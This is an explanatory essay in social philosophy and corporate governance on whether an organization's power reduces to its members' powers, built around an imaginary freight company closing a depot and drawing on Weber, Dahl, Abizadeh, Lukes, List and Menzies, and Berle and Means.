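# Whether an organization's power reduces to the power of its members

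## What power, organization and reduction mean

Companies, government agencies and states do things that change many people's lives, and in both ordinary speech and research, people credit the organizations themselves with the power to do so. The review *Corporate power and global value chains*, for instance, covers ways of conceptualizing the power of multinational firms. Individualists object that an organization acts only when some person acts, and conclude that the power belongs to people, such as shareholders, executives or officials. On a reductive account, an organization's power is nothing more than powers its members hold. On a non-reductive account, some organizations hold power in their own right, although they act only through members.

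An imaginary freight company has 100,000 shareholders, a board of five directors and a chief executive, and it runs a depot that a small town depends on. Under the company's rules, the chief executive proposes a closure and the board decides by majority, so three votes are enough. The company closes the depot. Who had the power to do that? The shareholders own the company, but most of them have never heard of the town. The directors voted for the closure, but none of them could have ordered it alone. The chief executive proposed it and signed the notices, but she needed the board's approval. Another possible answer is that the company itself had the power.

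### Power as a capacity

Power here means an agent's capacity to bring about an outcome, whether or not the agent uses that capacity. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023) traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described power as a person's means to obtain some future good. Abizadeh finds a modern version in Peter Morriss, who treats power as the capacity to effect outcomes.

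An organization can have a power without using it. The freight company had the power to close the depot throughout the years it kept the depot open. Even unused, that power may have mattered a good deal, because the town council might have kept local taxes low to give the company no reason to leave. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a similar case. A capitalist who owns and controls a giant corporation will move it elsewhere if taxes rise. The government knows this and keeps taxes low, so the capitalist doesn't have to move it. Abizadeh treats this as a separate kind of power, one that works without any intentional action by its holder. There is little doubt about whose power it is in his case, because one person both owns and controls the firm. It is harder to say whose power the freight company's is, because the company has many owners, a board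 and a chief executive.

Only agents hold power in this sense. A flood could also close the depot, but the river would not be powerful in the way that a company or a minister is. Pablo Gilabert makes the same distinction in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, noting that water can dissolve sugar but does not do so as an agent. He defines agents' power with respect to an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. If the freight company is so deep in debt that the depot will close whatever the board decides, then neither the company nor its directors have power over the closure on this definition, because they cannot determine whether it happens. This is so even if the company's name is on the notice.

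Under this restriction, anyone who thinks the company itself holds power must show that it is an agent of some sort. Gilabert discusses an account by the philosopher Rainer Forst on which a system of property rights helps to explain why capitalists have power over workers but holds no power itself, because it cannot act on intentions. An individualist could likewise treat the freight company as a set of rules that explains the power of certain people but has none itself.

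### Weber, Dahl and the four-place form

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He distinguished it from authority, the probability that a particular group of people will obey a command. A big bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel, but Weber held that it has authority over them only if it can give them orders and expect obedience. The freight company has authority over its drivers, who go where the dispatcher sends them. It has power but not authority over the town's shopkeepers, since it can ruin them but they take no orders from it.

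In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and p₂ the probability that B responds in that way if A does not. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is

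M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to about 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. For the depot, suppose the probability that the council grants the company a tax cut is 0.1 if nobody mentions closure and 0.7 if the company threatens it. M is then 0.6. Dahl also separated the base of an actor's power, meaning the resources the actor can exploit, from the means of exploiting it. The base is inert, so owning a depot doesn't influence any councillor until somebody makes use of that fact, for example by threatening to close the depot.

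M is defined for one act and one response, so it does not give a general ranking of the powerful. Dahl saw no valid way to combine changes in probability with the number of people affected and the range of things they can be made to do. There is therefore little point in asking whether the chief executive has more power than the shareholders without specifying what the power is over. Dahl also warned against inferring power from an organization chart. In his example, the president of an imaginary XYZ Corporation announces new policies and the top officials comply at once, so he seems to run the firm, but the head of the sales department had first suggested every one of those policies to him.

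Dahl called power a relation among people, but his list of possible actors includes offices, governments and nation-states as well as individuals. His definition therefore does not determine whether the company or its chief executive held the power over the depot, because one can calculate M with either as A.

The phrase "would not otherwise do" causes a different problem. Suppose all five directors vote for the closure. The depot would still have closed if any one of them had voted against, so by Dahl's standard it seems that no director exercised any power. Abizadeh presses this objection with a case in which three assassins push a car over a cliff when any two of them could have done it. He proposes asking whether the acts actually performed include a set that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been without a given person's act. (He adds a condition for cases in which another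 cause produces the outcome first.) Each director's vote meets this test, because any three votes are enough to close the depot and two are not. Each director therefore has partial power over the closure, and only together with others.

Cooperation is also built into the definition that Abizadeh gave in his earlier paper. Within a given social structure, an agent's social power is the capacity to effect outcomes, with the assistance of some agents, despite the resistance of others. The helpers or the resisters may be absent. Weber had made overcoming resistance essential to power. Abizadeh draws on Hannah Arendt for the thought that the capacity to get things done with other people's help is power too. The form has four places, and one can fill them for the depot in more than one way:

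| Agent | Outcome | With the help of | Despite the resistance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | The depot closes | At least three directors, the depot manager | The drivers' union, the town council, any director who votes no |
| Three directors | The depot closes | The chief executive, the depot manager | The drivers' union, the town council, any director who votes no |
| The company | The depot closes | Its lenders, a rival that takes over the routes | The drivers' union, the town council |

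If the company is the agent, as in the last row, it is unclear which column its own people belong in. It seems wrong to list the directors as helpers, because they do not help the company from outside, as a lender does. But if one does list them there, along with the chief executive and the depot manager, the individualist will ask what remains of the agent once all its people are in another column. Much of the disagreement about organizational power is over whether that question has a good answer.

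In *Partners and Patients*, Niko Kolodny (2023) objects that Abizadeh's form makes all power of agents social. The reason may be that if the places for helpers and resisters can both be empty, a hermit who can light a fire seems to have social power. Abizadeh has since remarked that, in a social setting, even the power to lift a boulder depends on other people not being disposed to prevent it, for instance because of property rules. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't cover the hermit, who has no neighbours.

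Kolodny's own version drops the requirement of resistance. An agent has social power when it can bring about an outcome with the help of some agents and thereby affect others, whom he calls patients. This version seems to fit the depot better. The baker across the road never resisted the closure, so Abizadeh's version leaves her out, although she is one of the people to whom the company's power matters most. Kolodny's version includes her. Here, power over another agent therefore means the capacity to affect what that agent does or undergoes. Kolodny's revision leaves the powerful agent's own role as open as before.

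### Three individualist claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* notes that arguments about individuals and social wholes form several separate disputes. Three individualist claims are easy to confuse, and only one of them is about power.

Ontological individualism is the claim that facts about individuals and their relations fix all social facts. If it is true, and two towns match in everything that every person does, believes, signs and is disposed to do, then a company cannot have closed its depot in one town and kept it open in the other. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. *Methodological individualism* (2008), a post on the Understanding Society blog, presents supervenience as less restrictive than reductionism. Reductionism requires that theories about social entities be reducible to statements about individuals,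 much as some materialists want to reduce mental states to facts about the nervous system.

Methodological individualism is the claim that social scientists should explain social facts by the actions and attitudes of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, by Joseph Heath, traces the doctrine to Weber. Weber did not object to talk of states and business corporations as if they were persons, but in sociology he wanted to treat them solely as the results of what particular persons do. This was because he counted behaviour as action only insofar as the acting individual attaches a meaning to it, and he thought that social science should make such meanings understandable. A Weberian would explain the closure by the chief executive's worry about fuel costs and the directors' trust in her figures.

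This doctrine differs from ontological individualism, although critics such as Leon Goldstein and Steven Lukes suspected that its later versions were ontological individualism in disguise. Lars Udehn, whom Heath cites, pointed out that being able to explain something through individuals does not mean that one should. A town planner, for example, may need no more explanation than "The depot closed because freight volumes fell." List and Spiekermann, in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science*, hold that political phenomena result from individual attitudes and behaviour, but that descriptions of individuals can miss what matters for an explanation.

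The remaining claim is that only individuals hold power, which gives the reductive account when applied to organizations. Abizadeh quotes a passage in which Michel Foucault came close to this claim, writing that to speak of the power of laws or institutions is to suppose that some people exercise power over others. Another argument for the claim starts from action. According to the encyclopedia entry *Individualism, Methodological*, the economist Ludwig von Mises held that individuals perform all actions. If that is right, and if power is a capacity to act, then only individuals seem to have power. *Power through*, an article on empowerment, observes that even writers who speak of "power with" others place that power in the individuals who act together.

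The depot example shows how ontological individualism can be true while the reductive account is false. No shareholder can close the depot alone. Neither can any director, because a closure takes three votes, nor the chief executive, because she needs the board. Yet the capacity to close it exists. It is fixed by facts about people, such as who sits on the board, which rules they accept, and whether the depot manager will lock the gates when the letter comes, but it does not follow that any of those people holds it. Similarly, what each singer can do fixes whether a choir can sing a four-part chord, but no singer can sing the chord. If the company holds the power to close the depot in the way that the choir holds the power to sing the chord, the reductive account is false, even though facts about people fix the company's power.

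An individualist can answer that three directors together are able to close the depot, and that three directors are just three people. This may well be right, but it is an argument about who holds the power, so the individualist has to show that a power people have only jointly, and only under the company's rules, still counts as theirs. The fact that companies depend on people cannot show this, since both sides accept it. Similarly, the non-reductive side cannot show that the company holds power just because explanations at the level of the company are useful, or even indispensable. Someone can accept that they are and still think that people hold all the power.

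### Members, offices and organizations

A member is a person who belongs to an organization or acts for it: an owner, director, executive, employee or official. Some company law uses the word more narrowly, to mean a company's shareholders. The freight company's drivers are members in the wider sense, but the baker is not.

An office is a position with duties and powers fixed by rules, and it continues when its holder leaves. Weber wrote that under legal authority, people owe obedience to an impersonal order, and they owe it to the person in an office only within the scope of that office. The depot manager who receives a closure letter from the chief executive will act on it. He would have no duty to obey if she told him to paint her house, and a closure letter she wrote a week after resigning would bind nobody. Dahl similarly ascribes power to a policeman acting in his role when he diverts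 traffic, whereas a bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all do so.

An organization is a body of people with offices, rules for making decisions, and resources that those rules allow it to use. The freight company, a ministry and a state all have these features, while a queue at a bus stop has none of them.

The first candidates for the agent are the people who seem closest to the power. These are the shareholders, who own the company, and then the executives, who run it. If executives can close depots only while they hold their posts, the power may belong to the office rather than to them. Board decisions suggest that the company's power may instead be the sum of what its members can do by voting. If votes don't account for all of it, members who intend to act together may have a power that separate voters lack. The organization itself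 becomes a serious candidate if these answers leave something out. AI systems come last because they raise doubts about the earlier answers. An AI system might do an executive's work without being a member, since members, as defined above, are persons.

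## What a successful reduction must show

An individualist who wants to reduce the freight company's power to its members' powers needs more than ontological individualism. According to *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, some philosophers once hoped to use it to defend methodological individualism, but practically nobody now believes this is possible. The founders and defenders of methodological individualism had other arguments.

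### The case for individualism

Weber argued that only persons attach meaning to what they do. The economist Joseph Schumpeter named the approach methodological individualism in 1908. He distinguished it from political individualism, so an economist could follow the method and still favour a strong state.

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins defended the doctrine in the 1950s, mainly as a claim about where explanation should stop. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, quotes his defence at length before attacking it. Watkins allowed that one large-scale fact can explain another, as full employment might explain inflation, but he called such explanations "half-way". A "rock-bottom" explanation deduces the large-scale fact from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals, who can stay anonymous. "The depot closed because freight volumes fell" is a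 half-way explanation. A rock-bottom one would have to show that any directors who believed the figures and wanted to protect the dividend would vote for closure. Watkins thought the only alternative to the doctrine was to believe that superhuman agents or factors are at work in history.

In a note, Watkins also answers the objection that individuals keep running into social obstacles. He agrees that they do, but holds that these obstacles, physical things aside, are other people, with their habits, inertia, loyalties and rivalries. The baker who cannot stop the closure faces five directors, a manager who follows the instructions in the letter, and drivers who won't strike. This is probably the individualist's best point about power, because it explains the company's apparent power over the baker as the readiness of individual people to act in certain ways.

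### Lukes's objection

Lukes asked what counts as a fact about an individual. Facts about someone's brain presuppose nothing about society. Facts about aggression presuppose consciousness but no group. Cooperation, esteem and power presuppose some social setting, though no particular institution. Cashing a cheque, saluting and voting presuppose particular institutions, such as banks, armies and elections.

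If the individualist restricts himself to facts about brains and drives, he needs a theory that leads from them to a board resolution, and Lukes thought nobody had given the slightest clue how to build one. If he allows facts like voting, his explanation may work, but raising a hand in a meeting counts as a vote only because the company has a board and a majority rule. Lukes objected that such an explanation still relies on the institution, which has merely been "swept under the carpet". He saw no reason to require that explanations mention the bank teller but not the bank.

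Many individualists reply that roles and norms are themselves facts about individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a role as a property of the person who has it, and a norm as an expression of people's beliefs about how they should act. On this view, the majority rule is a fact about what directors, lenders, judges and the depot manager accept. The reply is respectable, but it makes the dispute partly verbal. The encyclopedia observes that the two sides often talk past each other because they classify the same explanations differently.

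Lukes's objection also bears more on explanation than on power. A customer's power to cash a cheque presupposes a bank, but the customer holds that power. Likewise, a director's power to vote on a closure presupposes the company but belongs to the director. So an individualist can accept that nobody could describe the members' powers without mentioning the company's rules, and still say that the members hold all the power there is.

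Whether that is enough depends on what a reduction has to achieve. A strict standard requires translating every statement about the company into statements about people. A less strict one requires explaining the company's behaviour by what people do. A third requires only identifying the people whose choices make the difference to the outcome, and this is closest to the ordinary question of who had the power.

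### Translating statements about the company

Maurice Mandelbaum argued in 1955 that statements about organizations cannot be translated into statements about individuals alone. Defining a bank teller requires the concept of a bank, defining a bank requires concepts like legal tender and contract, and defining those requires further social concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few later holists thought this enough to make explanations in social terms indispensable. Much of the later debate concerned a weaker requirement, which comes from Ernest Nagel's account of how one theory reduces to another. The statement about people must be true in the same circumstances as the statement about the company, as a matter of scientific law, but the two need not have the same meaning. Philosophers call this link a bridge law.

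A link of this kind looks easy to supply for the depot, but it would fit only this company under its present rules. Five directors can vote yes or no in 32 ways, and 16 of these contain at least three yes votes. "The board decided to close the depot" is true when one of those 16 patterns occurs, and a list of the patterns mentions only five people. If the rules required unanimity, the list would shrink to one pattern, and it is useless for a family firm whose two owners settle things in conversation. This is the problem of multiple realizability. Indefinitely many arrangements of people can make up the same social property, such as being a church, so no single description of individuals matches it.

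*Is Multiple Realizability a Valid Argument against Methodological Individualism? (2017)* objects that the multiple realizability argument makes it impossible to identify social entities. If all board decisions have nothing in common at the level of people, it is unclear how anyone recognizes them as board decisions. A holist can answer that charters and company law settle which acts count as board decisions, but an individualist can give the same answer, treating charters and law as things that people accept.

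Logicians have a more exact result about statements that a group does something permissible. Suppose the chief executive and the depot manager carry out the closure together. In one town, each has only one way to do their part, and the outcome is acceptable. In another town, each must choose Monday or Tuesday for moving the last freight, and the outcome is acceptable only if they choose the same day. The chief executive chooses Monday and the depot manager chooses Tuesday.

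In the theorem, an action is permissible if no other available action is better. One action is better than another if its result is at least as good whatever everyone else does, and strictly better in some case. For the chief executive, neither day is better than the other, because each works if the manager chooses it too. So her choice is permissible, and by the same reasoning so is his. Their joint action is not permissible, because it leads to an unacceptable result and they could both have chosen Monday.

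"Each of them acts permissibly" is therefore a bad translation of "the pair acts permissibly". Perhaps a more complicated statement about the two individuals would do better. The theorem rules this out for a language with the following resources:

- plain facts, such as "the freight has left the depot", with "not" and "and"
- "whatever anyone does, it is true that ..."
- "this person sees to it that ...", meaning that the person's choice guarantees it whatever the others do
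- "this person acts permissibly"

The two towns show how the proof works. Suppose the plain facts are the same in both and none of them is about the day. Each person acts permissibly in both towns and can guarantee the same things, so every statement in the language has the same truth value in both. But the pair acts permissibly in only one of them. A translation of "the pair acts permissibly" would have to be true in that town and false in the other, so the language contains no translation.

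The general proof does the same for any group of two or more. It duplicates every option of every person and treats any combination in which the group's members choose mismatched copies as unacceptable. (If the group's action was originally impermissible, the mismatched combinations are treated as acceptable instead.) This changes the truth value of the statement about the group without changing that of any statement about an individual. Adding background conditions in the same language doesn't help unless they are contradictory. A later theorem shows that adding statements about whether smaller or overlapping groups act permissibly doesn't help either. The reduction needs such a statement about a larger group that contains the entire original group.

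The proof treats groups as sets of people and group actions as sets of individual actions, so it is consistent with the individualist's view of what exists. Its main limit is the restricted language it uses. With words for the days and a way to state which combinations are acceptable, one can describe exactly what went wrong in the second town while mentioning only two people. It remains open whether claims about group permissibility can, in general, be translated into some richer individualist language. The theorem also concerns what groups are permitted to do, whereas power concerns what they are able to do. And the theorem holds for any two people, including two strangers carrying a sofa downstairs. A failed translation is therefore poor evidence that an organization holds power.

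### Explaining what the company does

Explanation is a more promising standard, because it can give different answers for different organizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument in which Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit compare two explanations of a rise in crime. One lists the people who lost their jobs, became frustrated and turned to crime. The other cites the rise in unemployment and adds the information that if those people had not turned to crime, others would have.

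List and Spiekermann turn this thought into a condition. They hold that one property causes another if it systematically makes a difference to it, meaning that the second would be present if the first were present and absent if the first were absent. Suppose a social property would have had the same effect even if different facts about individuals had made it up. Then the actual facts about individuals fail the second half of the condition, because the effect would still have followed if others had taken their place. List and Spiekermann conclude that such cases need a higher-level explanation. Their example is the failed climate summit in Copenhagen, where there were very many parties with no common interest, and somewhat different delegates would also have failed.

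Suppose that over twenty years, under four chief executives, a freight company has closed every depot that lost money three years in a row. The present chief executive has her own reasons for the latest closure, but a town that wants to know whether its depot is safe would learn more from the bonus scheme, which rewards directors for cutting losses. If the company had closed such depots only under her, the town would learn more from her reasons.

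List and Spiekermann's condition is about the causes of events, while power is a capacity that may go unused. But one can put the capacity in the place of the event and ask what the power to close the depot depends on. Each half of the condition then gives a test:

- **Replacement test:** keep the organization's rules and resources, replace its people, and see whether the power remains.
- **Rules test:** keep the people, change the organization's rules, and see whether the power changes.

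Deriving the tests in this way, and using them as a pair, is this reference's own arrangement and not List and Spiekermann's.

In the replacement test, the company gets five new directors, a new chief executive and new shareholders, all competent and willing to follow its rules. The power to close the depot remains even if the new directors are fond of the town and never close anything, because three votes would still be enough and the manager would still lock the gates. In the rules test, everyone stays in place but a closure now requires all five votes. Three directors who want the depot closed have lost the power to close it, although their characters and wishes have not changed.

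*Do organizations have causal powers?*, a post on the Understanding Society blog, gives further reasons to expect rules to matter. In its example, a farm supervisor asks peach pickers to throw away bruised fruit but pays them by the weight of their baskets, so they have a reason to hide the bruised peaches at the bottom. If the pay rule changed, the same pickers would no longer have that reason. The post accepts that social scientists can trace effects like this to the incentives and behaviour of typical individuals, but says they need not do so every time before citing the organization as a cause.

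### The exclusion argument

An individualist may object that none of this shows that the company causes anything beyond what its members cause. The objection comes from the philosophy of mind, where Jaegwon Kim used it against the view that mental states cause behaviour in addition to the brain states they depend on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the underlying principle that events cannot have more than one sufficient cause.

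In the depot case, the argument starts from the fact that the company's decision consisted in what certain people did. Three directors voted yes, the chief executive signed the notices, and the manager locked the gates. These acts were sufficient for the closure. If the closure can have only one sufficient cause, the company's decision did not also cause it. The same reasoning applies to everything else the company has done, so the company never causes anything. And if it cannot cause anything, it has no capacity to bring about outcomes, and therefore no power.

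List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that whether a higher-level cause is excluded in this way is contingent. They treat causes as difference-makers, so one has to ask what would have happened without the proposed cause. Suppose directors Ames, Brandt and Cole voted yes, and Dunn and Ellis voted no. The rival causes are the board's majority decision and those three particular yes votes. Without a majority, the depot would have stayed open in every version of the case below.

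| Facts about the company | If a different majority had decided to close | If Ames, Brandt and Cole had not all voted yes | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn would have voted yes if one of the three had dropped out | The depot closes | The depot closes, with Dunn's vote | The majority decision |
| Dunn and Ellis would never have voted yes | The depot closes | The depot stays open | The majority decision and the three votes |
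| The manager obeys a closure letter only if Ames, Brandt and Cole all support it | The depot stays open | The depot stays open | The three votes |

When the manager's obedience depends on those three people, their votes exclude the company's decision as a cause, as the individualist claimed. But when Dunn is in reserve, the company's decision excludes their votes as a cause. This reverse exclusion occurs when the effect doesn't depend on which lower-level facts made up the cause, and List and Menzies think it supports the causal independence of higher-level properties.

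How far this reply succeeds depends on what causation is. Someone who thinks causes produce their effects, as a push produces a movement, will say that the manager caused the gates to close and the majority did not, because only the manager physically moved them. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) sides with List and Menzies, holding that this type of argument fails both on their account and on an interventionist one, which identifies causes by what would happen if somebody altered them. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) more cautiously holds that a higher-level explanation doesn't necessarily add anything just because the outcome varies with a higher-level condition. The explanation should also be proportionate, leaving out detail the effect doesn't depend on, and stable across a range of background conditions. The majority decision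 is a proportionate explanation when Dunn is in reserve, but if it would have closed the depot only under this particular manager, it is not a very stable one.

Even where the reply works, the majority decision can be a genuine cause of the closure while the power to make that decision belongs to directors acting together. With Dunn in reserve, no single director could have saved the depot by voting no. But Ames and Dunn could have saved it together, because if both had refused, only two yes votes would have been left. By Abizadeh's standard, Ames, Brandt and Cole each had partial power over the closure.

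### How the tests can mislead

The replacement test shows that a power doesn't depend on particular people, but not that the organization holds it. The power may belong to whoever fills the roles, for as long as they fill them. When a house key passes from one tenant to the next, the power to let people in belongs to the new tenant, not the house. Dave Elder-Vass attributes some powers to groups as wholes and others to individuals. A government as a whole can introduce a tax and a quartet can give a harmonized performance, while a boss can hire and fire as an individual. All of these powers can survive a change of personnel. Weber stressed that the workings of a bureaucracy can too, but this leaves open whether they survive because the organization is an agent with its own aims.

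The test can also mislead in the other direction. If all the company's people were replaced overnight, the newcomers might fail to close the depot only because they didn't know where the keys were. An organization relies on informal practices as well as written rules, and a sudden replacement destroys many of those practices. A fairer test replaces people gradually or gives the newcomers the knowledge they need for the job. If the power still disappears, for instance because the lenders trusted only the founder, there is good reason to attribute it to her.

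The rules test has a similar weakness, because individuals' powers depend on rules too. If a bank stops accepting cheques, its customers lose the power to cash them, but this does not show that the power was the bank's all along. The test also has to change the rules that people actually follow. If the directors have always done what the founder wanted, an amendment that requires five votes instead of three may alter nothing, as Dahl's warning about organization charts would suggest.

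But changing those rules means changing what people accept and expect of one another, so the people cannot stay entirely as they were. A follower of Watkins can then say that the rules test only compares one set of habits and loyalties with another. Somebody must still identify which members hold the power under the current rules.

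## Whether shareholders hold the firm's power

The freight company's shareholders have narrower legal powers than the everyday description of them as its owners suggests. They elect the directors, vote on a few large matters such as mergers and changes to the company's charter, and can sell their shares. They can also sue directors who breach their duties, usually on the company's behalf, but courts are reluctant to second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care.

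None of this lets the shareholders order the board to keep the depot open. In *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* (1906), a majority of the shareholders voted to sell the company's business, and the directors refused. The English Court of Appeal sided with the directors, because the company's articles gave management to them and the shareholders did not have the larger majority needed to change the articles. The freight company's shareholders would likewise have to replace the directors or change the rules, and the depot might close before they managed either.

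Legally, the shareholders do not even own the depot. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Gardiner Means (1931) noted that Henry Ford could point to the factories he "owned", but they all legally belonged to a corporation. This made little difference to Ford, who held all the shares with his family and could choose any board he liked, but it matters much more when 100,000 people hold the shares.

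### Why small shareholders rarely organize

Suppose the 100,000 shareholders have equal stakes, and closing the depot is a mistake that will cost the company $10 million. Each stands to lose $100. Learning enough about freight routes to judge the closure would take days, and one vote in 100,000 would almost certainly not change the result. Most shareholders would be sensible to throw away their voting papers, even though they would all be better off if somebody stopped the closure.

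A shareholder could campaign for a new board. Let G be the amount the company would gain, s the campaigner's share of the company, p the chance of winning and C the cost of the campaign. The campaign pays for itself only if

s × p × G > C

Writing to 100,000 shareholders and answering the board's arguments might cost $500,000. With an even chance of winning, the campaigner would need to own more than 10% of the company to expect a profit. An ordinary shareholder would spend $500,000 for an expected gain of $50. The existing board doesn't bear this expense itself because, as Means noted, the people in control can charge their side of the campaign to the company.

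The voting procedure also favours managers. Shareholders can stay away, attend the meeting, or sign a proxy, which hands their vote to a committee. Management picks that committee, so when ownership is scattered enough, managers can "virtually dictate their own successors". Means thought the nearest parallel was the Catholic Church, in which the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

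Even a fairly large shareholder can be outvoted. Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5% of the telephone company AT&T, four times as much as the next largest owner, and argued that this entitled him to representation on the board. But the directors voted another 36% of the stock, which the company held in its own treasury, and had proxies as well, according to Lipartito and Morii's *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*.

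In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, with the full support of the board. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers, and won 65% of the votes cast. So scattered shareholders can remove a chairman, but in this case they needed someone famous and rich to organize them. Means doubted that a less prestigious man could have done it with the same stake.

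### How Berle and Means sorted the largest firms

Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the separation of ownership and control famous in their book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). The phrase describes a firm whose owners do not direct it. Means had set out the method and the main counts in an article the year before. He distinguished ownership (having interests in an enterprise) from control (having powers over it) and management (acting for it). He said that, for practical purposes, control lies with whoever has the actual power to select the board of directors or a majority of it.

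He then sorted the 200 largest American non-financial corporations at the end of 1929: 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial firms. Together they held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

| Type of control | How Means recognized it | Share of firms | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | A compact group owns 80% or more | 6% | 4% |
| Majority ownership | A group owns between half and 80% | 5% | 2% |
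| Legal device | A small investment commands a majority of votes, or close to it | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A group dominates with less than half, usually at least about 20% | 23% | 14% |
| Management control | No dominant holder is known to have more than 5% | 44% | 58% |
| Receivership | The firm is in a receiver's hands | 1% | Negligible |

Firms whose largest holder had between 5% and 20% of the stock were usually under joint control, and Means counted each as half a firm under each controlling group. The Pennsylvania Railroad was an extreme case of management control. Its largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together had 2.7%.

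The most common legal device for controlling very large companies was the pyramid. An investor buys just over half of one company, which holds just over half of another, and so on. With n companies in the chain, the investor can control the last one with slightly more than (1/2)ⁿ of its value, or about an eighth when there are three companies. The investor needs even less if the companies also issue bonds and non-voting stock. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railroads with assets of over two billion dollars by investing less than twenty million.

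Other firms gave extra votes to a cheap class of shares. At Cities Service, a million preferred shares with a face value of one dollar together carried 27% of the votes. The remaining stock was so widely held that these votes were practically enough to control about a billion dollars of assets.

The book also claimed that the modern corporation had brought economic power that could compete "on equal terms with the modern state", a passage Tsuk quotes in *From Pluralism to Individualism*. In that passage the power seems to belong to corporations, but in the book's counts it belongs to the people who pick the board. The method could not have detected an organization that held power in its own right, because every firm except those in receivership had to be assigned to some person or group.

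Means reported having reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the firms. For some of the others he relied on "street knowledge", and he called many of the percentages "careful guesses". His classifications were least accurate for the industrial firms.

### Families, foreign firms and index funds

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin criticized this method in *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974), arguing that a list of shareholders cannot show who controls a firm. A family may spread its holding over trusts, relatives and other companies, so that no single entry looks large, and it may have allies among the banks and on the board. An investigator who finds no dominant shareholder may therefore have missed a controlling family. Zeitlin wanted researchers to study the ties of kinship and ownership around each firm. Niemonen (1982) later tried to identify the proprietary interests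 that had controlled the 200 largest American industrial corporations, in *The Effects of Corporate Control on Profit Rates & Dividend Payout Ratios*.

Zeitlin's objection to the 44% figure is good, but it does little to show that small shareholders hold the firm's power. If a hidden family controls the freight company, some owners have its power, but the other 99,990 or so have no more say in the decision than before.

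In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer (1999) studied the 20 largest listed firms in each of 27 rich economies. They traced shareholdings through any companies in between to an ultimate owner, and called a firm widely held if nobody had at least 20% of the votes. By this measure, 36% were widely held, while families controlled 30% and states controlled 18%. When they lowered the threshold to 10%, the widely held share fell to 24%. The United States was unusual, with 16 of its 20 firms widely held at the 20% threshold.

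The Berle and Means picture therefore describes one kind of firm, common in some countries and rare in others. Historians have disputed how well it fits even the United States. Cheffins and Bank (2009) surveyed that dispute in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* They found that the American pattern had been "anything but monolithic" but still considered the separation of ownership and control an appropriate reference point for American firms.

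Since then, much of the stock that small investors once held directly has moved into index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index. Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo (2017) found that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, would have been the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies if their holdings were combined. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) estimated that the three cast about a quarter of the votes at these companies.

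A block of that size could decide many elections, but Bebchuk and Hirst argue that the fund managers have little reason to use it against a board. Suppose one of them holds 8% of the freight company for its clients and charges them 0.1% a year. If it saved the company $10 million by stopping the closure, its clients would be $800,000 richer and the manager would earn about $800 more a year. Index funds separate ownership from control a second time, because the savers bear the gains and losses while the fund manager usually casts the votes. The manager is itself an organization, so anyone who traces the freight company's power to BlackRock has to ask who holds BlackRock's power.

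### The firm as a bundle of contracts

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling accepted that managers do not always serve owners, but they denied that this gives the firm power of its own. Their paper *Theory of the Firm* (1976) describes a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals, including shareholders, lenders, managers, workers and customers. They thought it seriously misleading to treat the firm as a person with motives or intentions.

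Their account of agency costs starts with a manager who owns the whole firm. If he spends $100 of its money on a grander office, he loses $100. If he then sells three-quarters of the shares, the same office costs him only $25, so he will want more such comforts. Buyers foresee this and pay less for the shares. The manager may therefore agree to audits, or bind himself in other ways, to get a better price. Agency costs are the sum of what the owners spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on binding himself, and the loss that remains because his decisions still differ from those that would serve the owners best.

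People keep buying shares in firms they cannot direct because they get a discount. The discount does not give them back the power to decide. If shareholders could settle every decision at no cost, they would have no need to monitor managers, and no loss would remain after monitoring. On Jensen and Meckling's account, the freight company's power over the depot is shorthand for what a set of contracts allows certain people, mostly managers and directors, to do.

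Some economists think the company is real all the same. Chassagnon (2013), in *Towards a Social Ontology of the Firm*, argues that a firm differs from a collection of individuals because it organizes them in a lasting way and changes how they act. Workers accept subordination in return for pay, come to identify with the firm's goals, and often make decisions without considering their own economic interest. He concludes that the firm has a causal power that does not reduce to its parts. He adds that the firm's components perish if the firm does, but the firm can survive the loss of its components.

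The last point is true of components only in their role as components. When the freight company shuts down, a driver loses that role but still exists. The broader argument is also less decisive than it looks, because an individualist can still say that the people the firm organizes hold its power jointly.

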